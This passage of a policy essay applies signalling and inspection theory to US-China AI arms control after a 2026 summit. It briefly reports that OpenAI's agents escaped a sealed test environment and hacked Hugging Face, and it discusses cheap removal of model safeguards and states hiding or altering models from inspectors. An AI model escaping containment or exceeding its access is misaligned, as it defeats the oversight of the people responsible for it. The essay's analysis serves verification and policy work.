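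The summit's ceremonies were also weak evidence of China's intentions. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and the two embraced. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quoted the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thought Beijing needed to stop a spiral of American export controls. China would want that whether it sought lasting peace or was playing for time, and it would send the honour guard in either case.

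On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department issued rules to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. American firms stood to lose business. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to lapse. An observer in Beijing who judged each act by what the United States could lose from it would give more weight to the chip rules than to anything said in Shenzhen.

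The rules indicate that Washington will make sacrifices to stay ahead, as Bessent said openly. A benign government that feared Chinese AI would do the same, and so would a hostile one seeking dominance, so the rules do not settle which kind of state the United States is. They do make friendly words less persuasive, especially if officials resemble the respondents in Kim's survey, who found hostile moves more credible than conciliatory ones. Zhu Feng, a scholar of international relations at Nanjing University, told The Straits Times that the summit would not change America's basic choice to compete and that China "need not harbour excessive illusions".

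After the summit, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and added, in remarks Frudd quoted, that "whoever wins SI wins". He and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they already had tariff cuts and an expiring trade truce to discuss. A signed text listing the decisions that humans must make would improve on the Shenzhen pledge, because each side could at least point to a breach if it discovered one.

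### When talk helps two benign states

The weak step in the case against talk is the assumption that, because every state wants its rival to hold back, every state will say the same thing. Baliga and Sjöström (2011) present this argument in *The Hobbesian Trap*, then show how talk can get around it.

In their model, two states choose at the same time whether to arm. Each state's cost of arming is known only to itself. A state that arms against an unarmed rival gains, and the unarmed state loses more than its rival gains. A few states have such low costs that they arm whatever the rival does. The others would rather not arm if the rival doesn't, but each fears that its rival is one of the few, or that its rival will arm out of the same fear. If the loss from being caught unarmed exceeds even the highest cost of arming, this fear spreads until every state arms.

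Before choosing whether to arm, the states can now exchange conciliatory or tough messages at no cost. States with the lowest costs of arming send the conciliatory message because they want to arm while a trusting rival does not, and states with the highest costs send it because they want peace. States in between do best to send the tough message, because they care more about knowing what the rival will do than about calming it.

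| Messages | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| Both tough | Neither arms |
| One tough, one conciliatory | Both arm |
| Both conciliatory | States with high costs hold back, states with low costs arm |

Conciliatory words carry some information in this arrangement because the states in the middle do not use them. A peaceable state that hears a conciliatory message can therefore rule those states out, so it has less to fear and holds back.

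How often talk prevents arming depends on the gain from catching a rival unarmed. Suppose that states' costs of arming are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that being caught unarmed means a loss of 1.2. Without talk, every state arms. With talk, the equations of Baliga and Sjöström imply that neither state arms in about 63 per cent of meetings when the gain is 0.01, which makes one state in a hundred certain to arm. At a gain of 0.001 the figure is about 85 per cent. At a gain of 0.1 the equations have no solution, and this kind of talk no longer works. At a gain of 0.01, a peaceable state that hears a conciliatory message and holds back still has about a 16 per cent chance of facing a rival that arms.

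For AI, talk should help most where neither government has much to gain from the other's mistake. Neither would benefit if the other's computers launched a nuclear weapon in error, so the Lima statement could usefully confirm that both leaders saw the danger alike. The incident channel and the protocol on non-state groups are similar cases. Talk should help least with a promise to slow down or cap military AI. A state that broke such a promise while the other kept it might gain a decisive advantage, and the arrangement fails when the possible gain is that large.

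Hostile words may be more informative than friendly ones. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, used a model to show that costless statements can still change how others see a state's intentions. In the model, a threatened state can arm, find allies or strike first, as well as back down or stand firm. A government that makes a menacing demand risks provoking one of the first three responses, which is a reason to believe that it means what it says, whereas a conciliatory statement carries no such risk.

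### When breaking a promise is expensive

Even a promise that takes little effort to make can bring punishment from voters, allies or the promiser's own officials if it is broken. A hostile state then has to weigh that punishment against what it would gain from the breach. In the Yoder and Haynes payoffs, a hostile state gains 1 by breaking a promise to cooperate, so it keeps the promise only if the expected punishment is greater than 1. If others would discover the breach one time in ten, the punishment has to be greater than 10.

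By that arithmetic, a pledge to keep humans in military decisions looks weak, because a government could break it inside a classified command without outsiders noticing. It is also unclear who would punish a violation. Xi faces no opposition party or free press that could expose him. The Straits Times reported that Democrats in the United States were preparing to push for tighter chip controls once the new Congress met in January. They seem more likely to attack Trump for conceding too much to China than for breaking a promise to it.

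Domestic law would be a stronger check. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgment in the American military's use of AI, but Congress had passed neither by November. A president who broke such a law would face American courts and congressional committees as well as a complaint from Beijing, so China would have more reason to believe an American pledge backed by such a law.

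Domestic opposition could also make a friendly American gesture toward China more convincing. According to the dissertation *Getting Your Message Across*, policymakers judge an adversary's reassurance by whether its leaders have put their own political position at risk. By that test, a president who offered China a real concession on AI while Congress demanded tougher controls would be more believable than one with the whole country behind the deal. The Shenzhen pledge was too vague to put Trump at much political risk.

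### When markets raise the price of words

An announcement can also become expensive when firms act on it. In Urpelainen's (2012) *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, two leaders can announce that they intend to cooperate, and companies under strong competitive pressure immediately start spending money to adapt. If the cooperation never comes, that money is wasted. A leader who plans to cheat is unwilling to mislead his own firms in this way, so he does not make the announcement, and a benign leader can then reveal his intentions just by speaking.

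This applies to few of the statements made so far about AI. No company has to build or scrap anything because two presidents want a human involved in military decisions. An announced limit on the computing power used to train AI would be different, because chip makers and data-centre builders would have to change their plans long before anyone could check compliance. Trump has shown that he cares about the losses this could cause. After the summit he told a Fox News reporter that he would accept reasonable rules but not if they were "going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reported. Beijing could therefore infer a good deal from an American limit on training, though Trump's remark suggests that one is unlikely.

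Urpelainen's result depends on conditions that AI may not meet. When markets are imperfect, the signal is fully clear only if firms prefer cooperation to the status quo. A chip exporter might prefer open trade with China, but a developer that expects to win a race has no such reason to welcome a limit. The leader must also care more about his firms' losses than about what he would gain by cheating, which is doubtful if he expects a decisive advantage. According to a note in *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, the result describes only the best of several possible outcomes, and in others the leaders' words have no effect.

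Firms act on an announcement only if they believe it, and Chinese firms have been wary. Bessent said in his interview that they had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip that Washington licenses for sale to China, while they tried to build up their own supply. Official pressure to buy Chinese may explain part of that. A buyer that has turned to domestic chips loses little if the United States later withdraws the licences, so American assurances about them put little money at stake.

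## What it costs a state to open its AI systems to a rival

Opening AI systems to a rival's experts, unlike issuing a declaration, gives them knowledge that the government cannot take back. How much harm this does depends partly on whether the rival is hostile.

### Methods the rival can copy

Much of the value of an advanced model lies in knowing how to build one. Training records would show a rival which approaches worked, so its engineers could skip the ones that did not. With the weights, they would not have to build the model at all. In *The Manhattan Trap*, an argument against racing to build superintelligence, Katzke and Futerman (2024) warn that a rival that stole an American project's weights could close part of the gap quickly and at little cost. A government that handed over its weights would give a rival the same advantage.

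A state that opens its AI systems to a rival gives away only what the rival does not already know, and the rival may already know some of the methods. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any government could fully secure a government AI project, and note that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. But the state cannot measure how much it would give away, because it may not have noticed every theft.

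Governments have sometimes accepted the risk of spying that comes with inspections. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors to spy on the Western nuclear industry, according to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023). But they still saw an advantage in inspections, because Moscow would have less reason to attack if it could check that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

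### Weak points and war plans

For Iraq in the 1990s, weapons inspections carried risks beyond the theft of its designs. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, examine why it still obstructed inspections that could have confirmed the suspension. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. To be thorough, inspectors had to enter the palaces where Saddam lived and question the Special Security Office, which both guarded him and concealed the weapons programmes. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

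A rival's experts who came to count the chips in a data centre would also see its guards, power supply and network connections. Vaynman and Volpe note that an adversary can use what it learns from civilian sites to choose wartime targets or prepare peacetime sabotage. A rival allowed to test a running model might also discover inputs that make the model fail, keep quiet about them, and try them later on a military system built from the same model.

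Visitors may also learn about weapons that have nothing to do with the visit. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile facilities anytime, anywhere. American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. Briefings on military AI would raise a similar problem. If a government showed which commands relied on a system to plan supply routes, a rival could infer where those commands expected to fight.

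### Proof of a lead or a lag

Opening its AI systems also reveals how strong a state is. If it is far ahead, the news may frighten the rival more than the gesture reassures it. Suppose a rival counts domination by the leader as a loss of 100 and a preventive war as a loss of 30. It sees an even chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and an even chance that the leader is hostile. The expected loss from waiting is 25, which is less than the loss from war, so the rival waits.

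Now the leader opens its best system. The rival lowers its estimate of the chance that the leader is hostile from 50 to 40 per cent. But it has also seen what the system can do, and puts the chance of a decisive advantage at 90 per cent. The expected loss from waiting has risen to 36, so war looks better. To offset this, the opening would have had to lower the estimated chance of hostility to less than one third. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an honest opening by a benign state could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

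Katzke and Futerman think a rival might hold off if it believed it could still win the race. If a state opened its systems and revealed a wide lead, the rival would lose that belief. Giving away training methods would narrow the lead and might calm the rival, so a loss the state would normally try to avoid could make it safer. Secrecy might not protect the leader either, because Katzke and Futerman expect that China could tell from energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activity that the United States was close to superintelligence.

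A state that is behind has the opposite worry, that openness will expose its weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers feared that France would stop believing in Britain's guarantee against a German attack once it saw the stocks. A government whose AI lagged behind its public claims could likewise expect more pressure from its rival and more doubt among its allies if it opened its systems.

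### Firms, allies and opponents at home

In the United States, private firms own most of what a Chinese inspector would want to see. They would bear the commercial loss from a visit, while the government would gain most of the diplomatic benefit. Vaynman and Volpe report that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets. Allies could object for similar reasons, since data centres contain equipment designed or made in several countries.

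Private ownership can also make an opening safer. Coe and Vaynman compare a state that has a free press and civilian-run sites to one where the government controls the news and the military runs the sites. The first has fewer secrets near the inspected equipment, while inspections in the second may expose corruption, a weak economy or disagreement within the army. If the United States and China resemble these two states, an opening would expose more trade secrets in the United States and more state secrets in China. The American advantage shrinks as the US armed forces buy more of their AI from the firms inspectors would visit.

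Politicians who approve an opening also take a political risk. During the missile negotiations, American experts who usually supported arms control worried about "Soviets crawling around our most sensitive production facilities". A president who invited Chinese inspectors into an American laboratory could expect stronger objections from Congress, where many members want tighter chip controls. Patell and Guest argue that reassuring an adversary also serves American interests, because the United States would itself suffer in a preventive war. They add that at some points in the Cold War the country deliberately designed its nuclear forces for stability, even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war. That argument may persuade officials, but an opponent could still use photographs of the visit to turn voters against the president.

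In the second half of the 1980s, the Soviet leadership concluded that its generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspections would have little effect on the balance of power. It then accepted them. A ministry's claim that openness would endanger the country therefore deserves some suspicion, since the ministry may be protecting itself.

### The transparency-security trade-off

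Coe and Vaynman used these security losses to explain, in general, why states so rarely agree to limit weapons. An inspection must reveal enough to show that a state is not cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains by attacking or arming against it. In their model, one state might arm, and a rival tries to dissuade it by offering concessions in return for a promise not to. The first state can stay closed, leaving the rival to depend on spies and satellites, or open itself to inspection, which makes cheating easier to catch.

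A simplified example shows how the two demands conflict. Suppose each attempt to build a weapon costs 1 and succeeds one time in ten. Success takes ten attempts on average, so an agreement not to build saves 10, and this is the most the rival can offer as a reward. The weapon would be worth 50 to the state that built it, so each attempt brings 5 on average, a net gain of 4.

A state that cheats loses the reward if its attempt succeeds, because the weapon then becomes known, or if the attempt fails and the rival detects it. If the chance of success is 0.1 and inspectors detect one failed attempt in three, the chance of losing the reward is 0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.4. The expected loss is then 4, which cancels the gain. With any lower chance of detection, the state gains by cheating. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum chance of detection the transparency requirement.

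The state can also bar inspectors and start building openly, which is again worth 4 to it, so it will insist on keeping at least 4 of the 10. That leaves the rival with at most 6. If inspections teach the rival something that would let it gain more than 6 by attacking or arming, it will break the agreement. The inspected state can foresee this and will refuse the inspections. Coe and Vaynman call the limit on what inspectors may learn the security requirement.

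| Value of the weapon | Chance of detection needed | Most the rival may gain from what it learns |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 9 |
| 50 | 1 in 3 | 6 |
| 80 | 2 in 3 | 3 |

The more valuable the weapon, the more inspectors must see and the less harm an agreement can tolerate from what they learn. The table omits discounting of later payoffs and any harsher punishment the rival could inflict using what it learned. It also holds the savings from an agreement at 10. If the alternative were a ruinous war, the savings would be larger and both requirements easier to meet.

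Coe and Vaynman found the pattern in three periods. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could count without inspections. The same governments reached no agreement on aircraft or armies, which they could not check without inspections. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed to abolish their intermediate-range missiles in 1987 after negotiators reduced what inspectors would see. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Case studies cannot rule out that the governments would have failed to agree anyway, but internal documents show officials weighing this trade-off between inspection and secrecy at the time.

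The security requirement is harder to meet when a state opens its systems voluntarily. In the model, a rival that exploits what it has learned loses an agreement it values, whereas a rival that has promised nothing in return for a visit has less to lose. The state can compensate by choosing what to show, but then it may show too little to convince the rival.

Coe and Vaynman treat the loss of secrets to inspectors only as an obstacle, since thorough inspection would make trust unnecessary. But the loss can help a state prove it is benign, provided a hostile state would lose more by doing the same.

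### When civilian and military uses look alike

According to Vaynman and Volpe, the severity of the trade-off depends on how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armies and businesses use it. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widespread, a close look reveals many other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe place technologies with both properties in a "dead zone", where they expect attempts at arms control to fail.

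They tested this on 24 weapon technologies. Military nuclear technology is hard to tell apart from civilian nuclear technology, since the same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material, but it has few uses and is separate from the rest of the army and the economy. States have therefore accepted intrusive inspections of it. Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space systems since 1970 fall into the dead zone. The only agreement in that zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious problems with verification.

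A technology can move into the dead zone, as satellites did. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell scientific ones from those that carried strategic weapons. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and companies were coming to depend on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets asked for limits on the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information.

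General-purpose AI appears to belong in the same zone. Vaynman and Volpe judge how distinguishable a technology is by its physical properties, how it is developed and deployed, and how quickly users can convert it from civilian to military use. The same chips can train a model that writes advertisements and one that plans air strikes, and much of the training is the same. An army can run the model on a closed network that outsiders never see. Converting it may take only new instructions or a short period of further training. Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone determines the outcome. Their dataset also leaves out technologies that merely support weapons, as AI often does, but they expect that most of these would count as both indistinguishable and widely used.

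### Would superintelligence be easier to inspect?

Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but think the trade-off is manageable for superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. They argue that a project to build one would stand out because it would need the largest data centres and recognisable AI chips. The rest of the economy would not depend on the project until it succeeded. A state could limit what inspectors learned by keeping the training site apart from the computers that run its military AI. Satellites and other intelligence could find the construction without anyone's permission, so this part of the checking would reveal nothing new.

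The argument works best for a treaty that bans training runs above a certain size, because observers would only have to measure size. It is much less useful to a state that wants to prove what a large data centre is for. A firm training a commercial model and a government seeking a decisive advantage could put up the same buildings and buy the same chips. A rival watching from space learns that the state is strong, which may alarm it, but learns little about the state's intentions. For that, it would need to see inside, which brings back the trade-off. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a note that their conclusion weakens if developers can spread training across many sites or build superintelligence with much less computing power.

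They add that the danger of a race is so great that states would accept a relatively high risk of leaks to avoid one. In their payoff table, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the table gives 2 to the state that holds back and 0 to the one that races. These last two numbers appear to be swapped, because as printed they make holding back best whatever the rival does, while the text says that each state should race if the other does. With the two numbers exchanged, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

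The threshold is that low because a state loses almost nothing by trusting wrongly. A state that holds back while its rival races gets 0, only 1 less than if both had raced. Yet the argument assumes that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If the state left behind got −31 instead of 0, it would need to be more than 80 per cent sure that its rival would also hold back. Katzke and Futerman would reply that the winner could also lose control of its AI or see its own democracy collapse, so a rational rival would not want to race. That may be right, but it would only deter a rival that believed it. A rival that thinks it can control a superintelligence still has a reason to cheat, and inspectors would have to convince a state that fears such a rival that it is not cheating.

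### Four ways to pay for a signal

The losses differ in when a state suffers them and whether it can avoid them. In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A state can *sink costs*, accepting an immediate loss that it cannot recover, or *tie its hands*, so that it suffers a loss later only if it breaks its word. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds the two missing combinations. A state suffers *instalment costs* later, whatever it does. It suffers *reducible costs* at the start, but can recover them by keeping its word.

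Building a nuclear base in an ally's country is a sunk cost, and keeping the base running adds instalment costs. Quek's example of a reducible cost comes from the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. The evacuation had an immediate cost, but it would have made a war less costly for the United States, so it made his threat to fight more credible.

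Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the four forms to AI in its 2023 study *Decoding Intentions*. The table pairs the study's examples with ways a state could open its AI systems to a rival that would impose the same kind of cost.

| Form of cost | When the state pays | CSET's examples | A comparable opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models | A public promise to admit inspectors |
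| Sunk | At once, for good | Licensing rules, large test facilities | Handing over weights or training records |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification, accounting for chips in data centres | Regular visits to a data centre |
| Reducible | At once, but recoverable | Models whose workings people can understand more easily | Moving civilian training away from military sites |

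The last opening would be expensive at first, but the state could earn the money back if it kept the separate site civilian and foreign customers trusted it enough to buy its services. Most real openings would mix these forms. For example, a government could tie its hands by announcing a programme of annual visits, sink money into a reception centre, and pay further costs in instalments as it receives the visitors each year.

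Each form of costly signal has a weakness. A government can cancel regular visits, so a rival will discount future ones. A leader can tie their hands with a public promise, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit from the breach. Handing over model weights remains a real loss, but the rival keeps them even if it turns out to be hostile.

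Some of CSET's examples of costly signals reveal little about intent. A large test facility, for instance, would also be useful to a hostile government. CSET defines a costly signal by what the sender would lose if it broke its word, which is a looser standard than asking whether a hostile state would find the act too costly to copy. The study also looked at military AI, American promotion of "democratic AI" and companies' releases of language models, and found that signals can be more costly than the sender intended. Talk of democratic AI could alienate partners who do not share those values and invite charges of hypocrisy. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* lists tensions between transparency, privacy and security among the trade-offs, and advises governments to decide whether to reveal a capability, how, and through which channels.

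Quek also tested how convincing each form of cost is. In 2017 he asked 1,707 American adults about a dispute in which one country threatened war unless another withdrew from a territory. Each respondent read about one form, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out its threat.

| Form of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
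|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made a threat clearly more believable only if it was a reducible cost. Low costs of the other three types did no better than no cost, perhaps because respondents saw a half-hearted effort as a sign of weak commitment. A high instalment cost was not significantly more convincing than no cost.

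The comparison across forms is less reliable than it looks in the table. At zero cost, every form should get the same rating, but the average ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording probably influenced people. Quek tested threats, and promises of restraint might work differently. If the pattern carries over to promises, a government that wants to reassure a rival would do better with an expense that it recovers by behaving well than with a token visit.

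### When the convincing gesture is too dangerous

In 2006 the political scientist Evan Montgomery raised the "Goldilocks" objection that a gesture large enough to convince a rival may be too dangerous for a benign state to make. Kydd's answer is to start with a smaller step, which works only if a state can open its systems a little at a time. A government can show one data centre before it shows ten, or share the results of one test, but it cannot usefully hand over a tenth of a model's weights. It could hand over an older model, but the rival would learn little about the current one. A lead is also hard to disclose gradually, since a single demonstration may be enough to convince the rival that it is losing.

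## When openness tells a benign state from a hostile one

A government that gives up some secrets to show a rival that it is benign can persuade the rival in two ways. The rival may conclude that a hostile government would have lost too much by revealing the same things, in which case the openness works as a costly signal. Or the rival's experts may see something that a hostile government could not have staged, in which case the openness works as evidence.

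### Payment and evidence

A government that hands over the training records of a system built for a surprise attack loses the surprise, and may also expose a programme the rival had not known about and written instructions that would incriminate the government. A benign government has no such plans to expose, so the offer itself can give the rival some evidence of benign intent, even before its experts read the records.

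Training records are evidence only if experts read them and could spot a forgery. Full records are hard to forge, unlike a summary written for visitors, because the data, computing power and finished model must all be consistent with one another.

Evidence can inform a rival even when the state it concerns loses nothing by its release. A satellite photograph of a data centre does this even if the owner never wanted it taken. A sacrifice seldom shows benign intent without such evidence, because a hostile government that can forge its records, or move the incriminating ones before the visit, gives up no more than a benign one does by inviting experts in. Yoder writes that a signal is more credible the more a dishonest sender would lose, on balance, by sending it. When a state opens its AI systems, that loss depends largely on how much it can hide.

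Jervis drew a related distinction in an earlier book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). He used the word *signal* for a statement or act whose meaning depends on an understanding between sender and receiver, like the phrasing of a diplomatic note. A hostile state can send one as easily as a benign state can. An *index* is a statement or act that observers believe is closely tied to the sender's abilities or intentions, so it is itself some evidence of them. A government that calls its AI programme peaceful is sending a signal in this sense, while the electricity a data centre draws is an index of how much computing it does. The costly signals of later theory are closer to his indices, because the receiver relies on the loss the sender accepts and can ignore its words.

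A state that discovers which indices its observers rely on can try to manipulate them, as Jervis recognised. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) discusses the same problem among AI companies. One property it considers is "fakeability", or how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it stands for. An act may also lose its meaning once everyone knows that it counts. If Washington announced that it judged China's intentions by the number of safety tests Chinese laboratories published, the laboratories would publish more tests and Washington would learn less from the number.

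### When silence looks like guilt

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument about sellers who know more than their customers. If a seller can prove how good its product is, and can stay silent but cannot lie, customers will assume the worst when it stays silent. Every seller except the worst therefore has a reason to disclose its product's quality.

The same reasoning applies to states. Suppose ten governments have AI programmes, one at each grade from 1, built for attack, to 10, entirely harmless. Each can prove its grade or say nothing. If all ten are silent, the rival treats each as average, at 5.5, so the government with grade 10 does better by proving its grade. The average of the silent nine then falls to 5, so the government with grade 9 does better by proving its grade too, and so on until only the most threatening government is silent.

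Arms control has a rule with a similar effect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that inspectors may presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation.

The argument fails when disclosure does a government enough harm. Suppose being thought one grade safer is worth 1 to a government, and proving its grade loses it 2 because the proof exposes secrets unrelated to any attack. The governments with grades 10 down to 6 still disclose. The government with grade 5 would be taken for a 3 if it stayed silent, so disclosing would gain it 2 and lose it 2, and it has no reason to do so. The five governments with grades 5 down to 1 therefore stay silent, though some of them are fairly harmless. A rival that takes their silence for guilt will misjudge them, as American officials misjudged Saddam Hussein's obstruction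 of inspectors. American AI companies would lose a valuable product if they published the weights of their best models, so Chinese officials can infer little from their keeping the weights secret.

Inferring guilt from silence also fails when the rival does not know what there was to disclose. Suppose that, of 100 governments, 25 hold records that would clear them, 25 hold incriminating records, and 50 kept no records. The first 25 publish. Of the 75 that stay silent, one in three is hiding something, but all 75 will say they have nothing to show. The problem is worse for a suspected second AI programme, because a government without one has no document that proves its absence. A treaty can require each side to declare what exists, so that any omission is a breach, but voluntary openness need not include such a declaration.

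### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose a rival's trust, meaning the probability it assigns to a state being benign, is 0.3, and a benign state always passes an inspection. Of 100 such states, 30 are benign and all of them pass. If a hostile state passes 60 per cent of the time because it can hide a second programme, 42 of the 70 hostile states also pass. Then 30 of the 72 states that pass are benign, so a pass raises trust to about 0.42. If a hostile state passes only 10 per cent of the time, 7 of the 70 pass, and trust rises to 30/37, or about 0.81.

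This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. With *h* for the chance that a hostile state passes:

new trust = *t* / (*t* + (1 − *t*)*h*)

| Trust before | Hostile states pass 90% of the time | 60% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.91 |

With Yoder and Haynes's payoffs, a benign state cooperates once it is more than 50 per cent sure that its rival is benign. If it starts out 30 per cent sure, a passed inspection can make it sure enough to cooperate only if fewer than 43 per cent of hostile states would pass. If misplaced trust would be disastrous and the state has to be 90 per cent sure, the inspection must pass fewer than 5 per cent of them.

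Repeated inspections help only if each one could catch a hostile state that passed the earlier ones. If inspectors pick sites at random and a hostile state has a 60 per cent chance of passing each visit, five clean visits raise trust that a state is benign from 0.3 to about 0.85. But if 60 per cent of hostile states pass because their second programme is somewhere the inspectors never go, the same states pass every time, and trust stays at about 0.42 after the first visit.

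A hostile government usually knows whether it would pass. The 28 that would fail have good reason to refuse, since they would give up secrets and also be caught. If they all refuse, the 72 governments that admit the inspectors all pass. The rival's trust then rises to 0.42 as soon as a government agrees to be inspected, and the clean result does not raise it further. An inspection can therefore raise trust even if it never finds anything, provided that hostile governments expect it to be thorough.

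Benign governments sometimes fail inspections too, perhaps because of careless record-keeping. If they pass 90 per cent of the time and hostile governments pass 60 per cent, a pass raises trust from 0.3 to 0.39 and a failure lowers it to 0.10. A benign government that fears failing by mistake may prefer to stay closed, which is another reason why secrecy is weak evidence of hostility.

### A showcase, and a model that changes afterwards

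The most obvious way for a hostile state to pass as benign is to show one model and keep another secret. Baker and colleagues therefore separate two tasks for inspectors, who have to check that the declared computing is what the state says it is and also that no undeclared computing exists. However thorough the first check is, a state with a secret model can pass it by describing its declared computing accurately.

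But keeping two programmes is expensive, which can make an opening more informative. Suppose a rival estimates that a state owns a million AI chips, give or take a tenth. If the state opens sites that hold 300,000 of them, it could have as many as 800,000 elsewhere. If it opens sites that hold 950,000, it has at most 150,000 left, still a large cluster but a much smaller threat. A decoy that size would use up most of the chips a hostile state needed for its real work, especially where chips are scarce. They may be scarce in China. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* relayed a report in November 2026 that the Chinese developer Zhipu had delayed its releases because it could get fewer advanced chips.

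A state can also show inspectors its only model and alter it after they leave. The House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on China (2026) estimated that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's latest published model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. If inspectors test only how the model behaves, nearly every hostile state will pass, so passing should barely increase the rival's trust. Facts that take longer to change stay informative for longer. The number of chips in a building is one such fact. Another is the record of how a model was trained, since later training cannot alter what happened earlier.

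### A well-behaved system in the service of its government

Suppose the rival could rule out both tricks. It has seen the only model there is and knows that nobody will change it. In weeks of testing, the system has never lied or broken out of its test environment, and it has done just what its operators asked. Researchers would call such a system well aligned, meaning roughly that it does what its makers want.

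A hostile government wants a well-aligned system as much as a benign government does, and perhaps more, since a surprise attack that depends on unreliable machines may fail. If both types pass the test equally often, trust stays at 0.3. The system may also refuse to help inspectors with an attack but accept the same request from its own country's generals.

To learn whether a government is benign, inspectors would have to find out which of its orders the system refuses. Suppose that 20 per cent of benign governments, but only 5 per cent of hostile ones, would build a system that never helps to attack another country's networks, whoever gives the order. If a rival initially put the probability that a government was benign at 0.3, it would raise that estimate to 0.63 on finding such a system and lower it to 0.27 on finding none. The fall would be small because most benign governments want the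 means to hit back, and so would not build such a system either. The test is therefore useful to the few governments willing to give up that ability, but the rival would learn little about the rest.

### Disclosure that law or the press compels

Some openness is not a government's choice. If a law requires every AI company to publish its safety tests, companies will publish them under benign and hostile governments alike, so publication is not a costly signal of benign intent. It may still be better evidence than voluntary disclosure, because the government did not choose what to show. The two House committees, for example, reported that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can match Chinese ones "at the price and performance the market demands". They were writing for American voters and officials, so Beijing has little reason to suspect that they staged the admission for its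 benefit.

A free press also makes the absence of reports about a hostile programme more informative. Suppose reporters would uncover such a programme half the time in one country and 5 per cent of the time in another. If no story appears, a rival that put the probability of benign intent at 0.3 should raise it to 0.46 for the first country and 0.31 for the second. These figures are invented, and they are too generous for classified military work, which reporters reach less often than they reach private companies.

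American and Chinese AI companies do differ in how much they disclose. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* (October 2026), Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed several security incidents involving their own AI agents, although no comprehensive federal rule required them to. In one, OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Colville noted that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no policies for whistleblowers. Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, published a list of software flaws that its model GLM-5.3 had found, but later took it down and said that future findings would go through state databases.

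American officials therefore cannot conclude much from the absence of a reported Chinese incident on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in. They also cannot treat the silence as a sign that Beijing is hiding one, since Chinese companies would say just as little if nothing had happened.

A government can still signal benign intent through compulsory disclosure if it passes the law when nothing forces it to. Repeal would be public, so a government that planned to hide a programme later would make that harder by passing the law.

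### Openness from a state with little to lose

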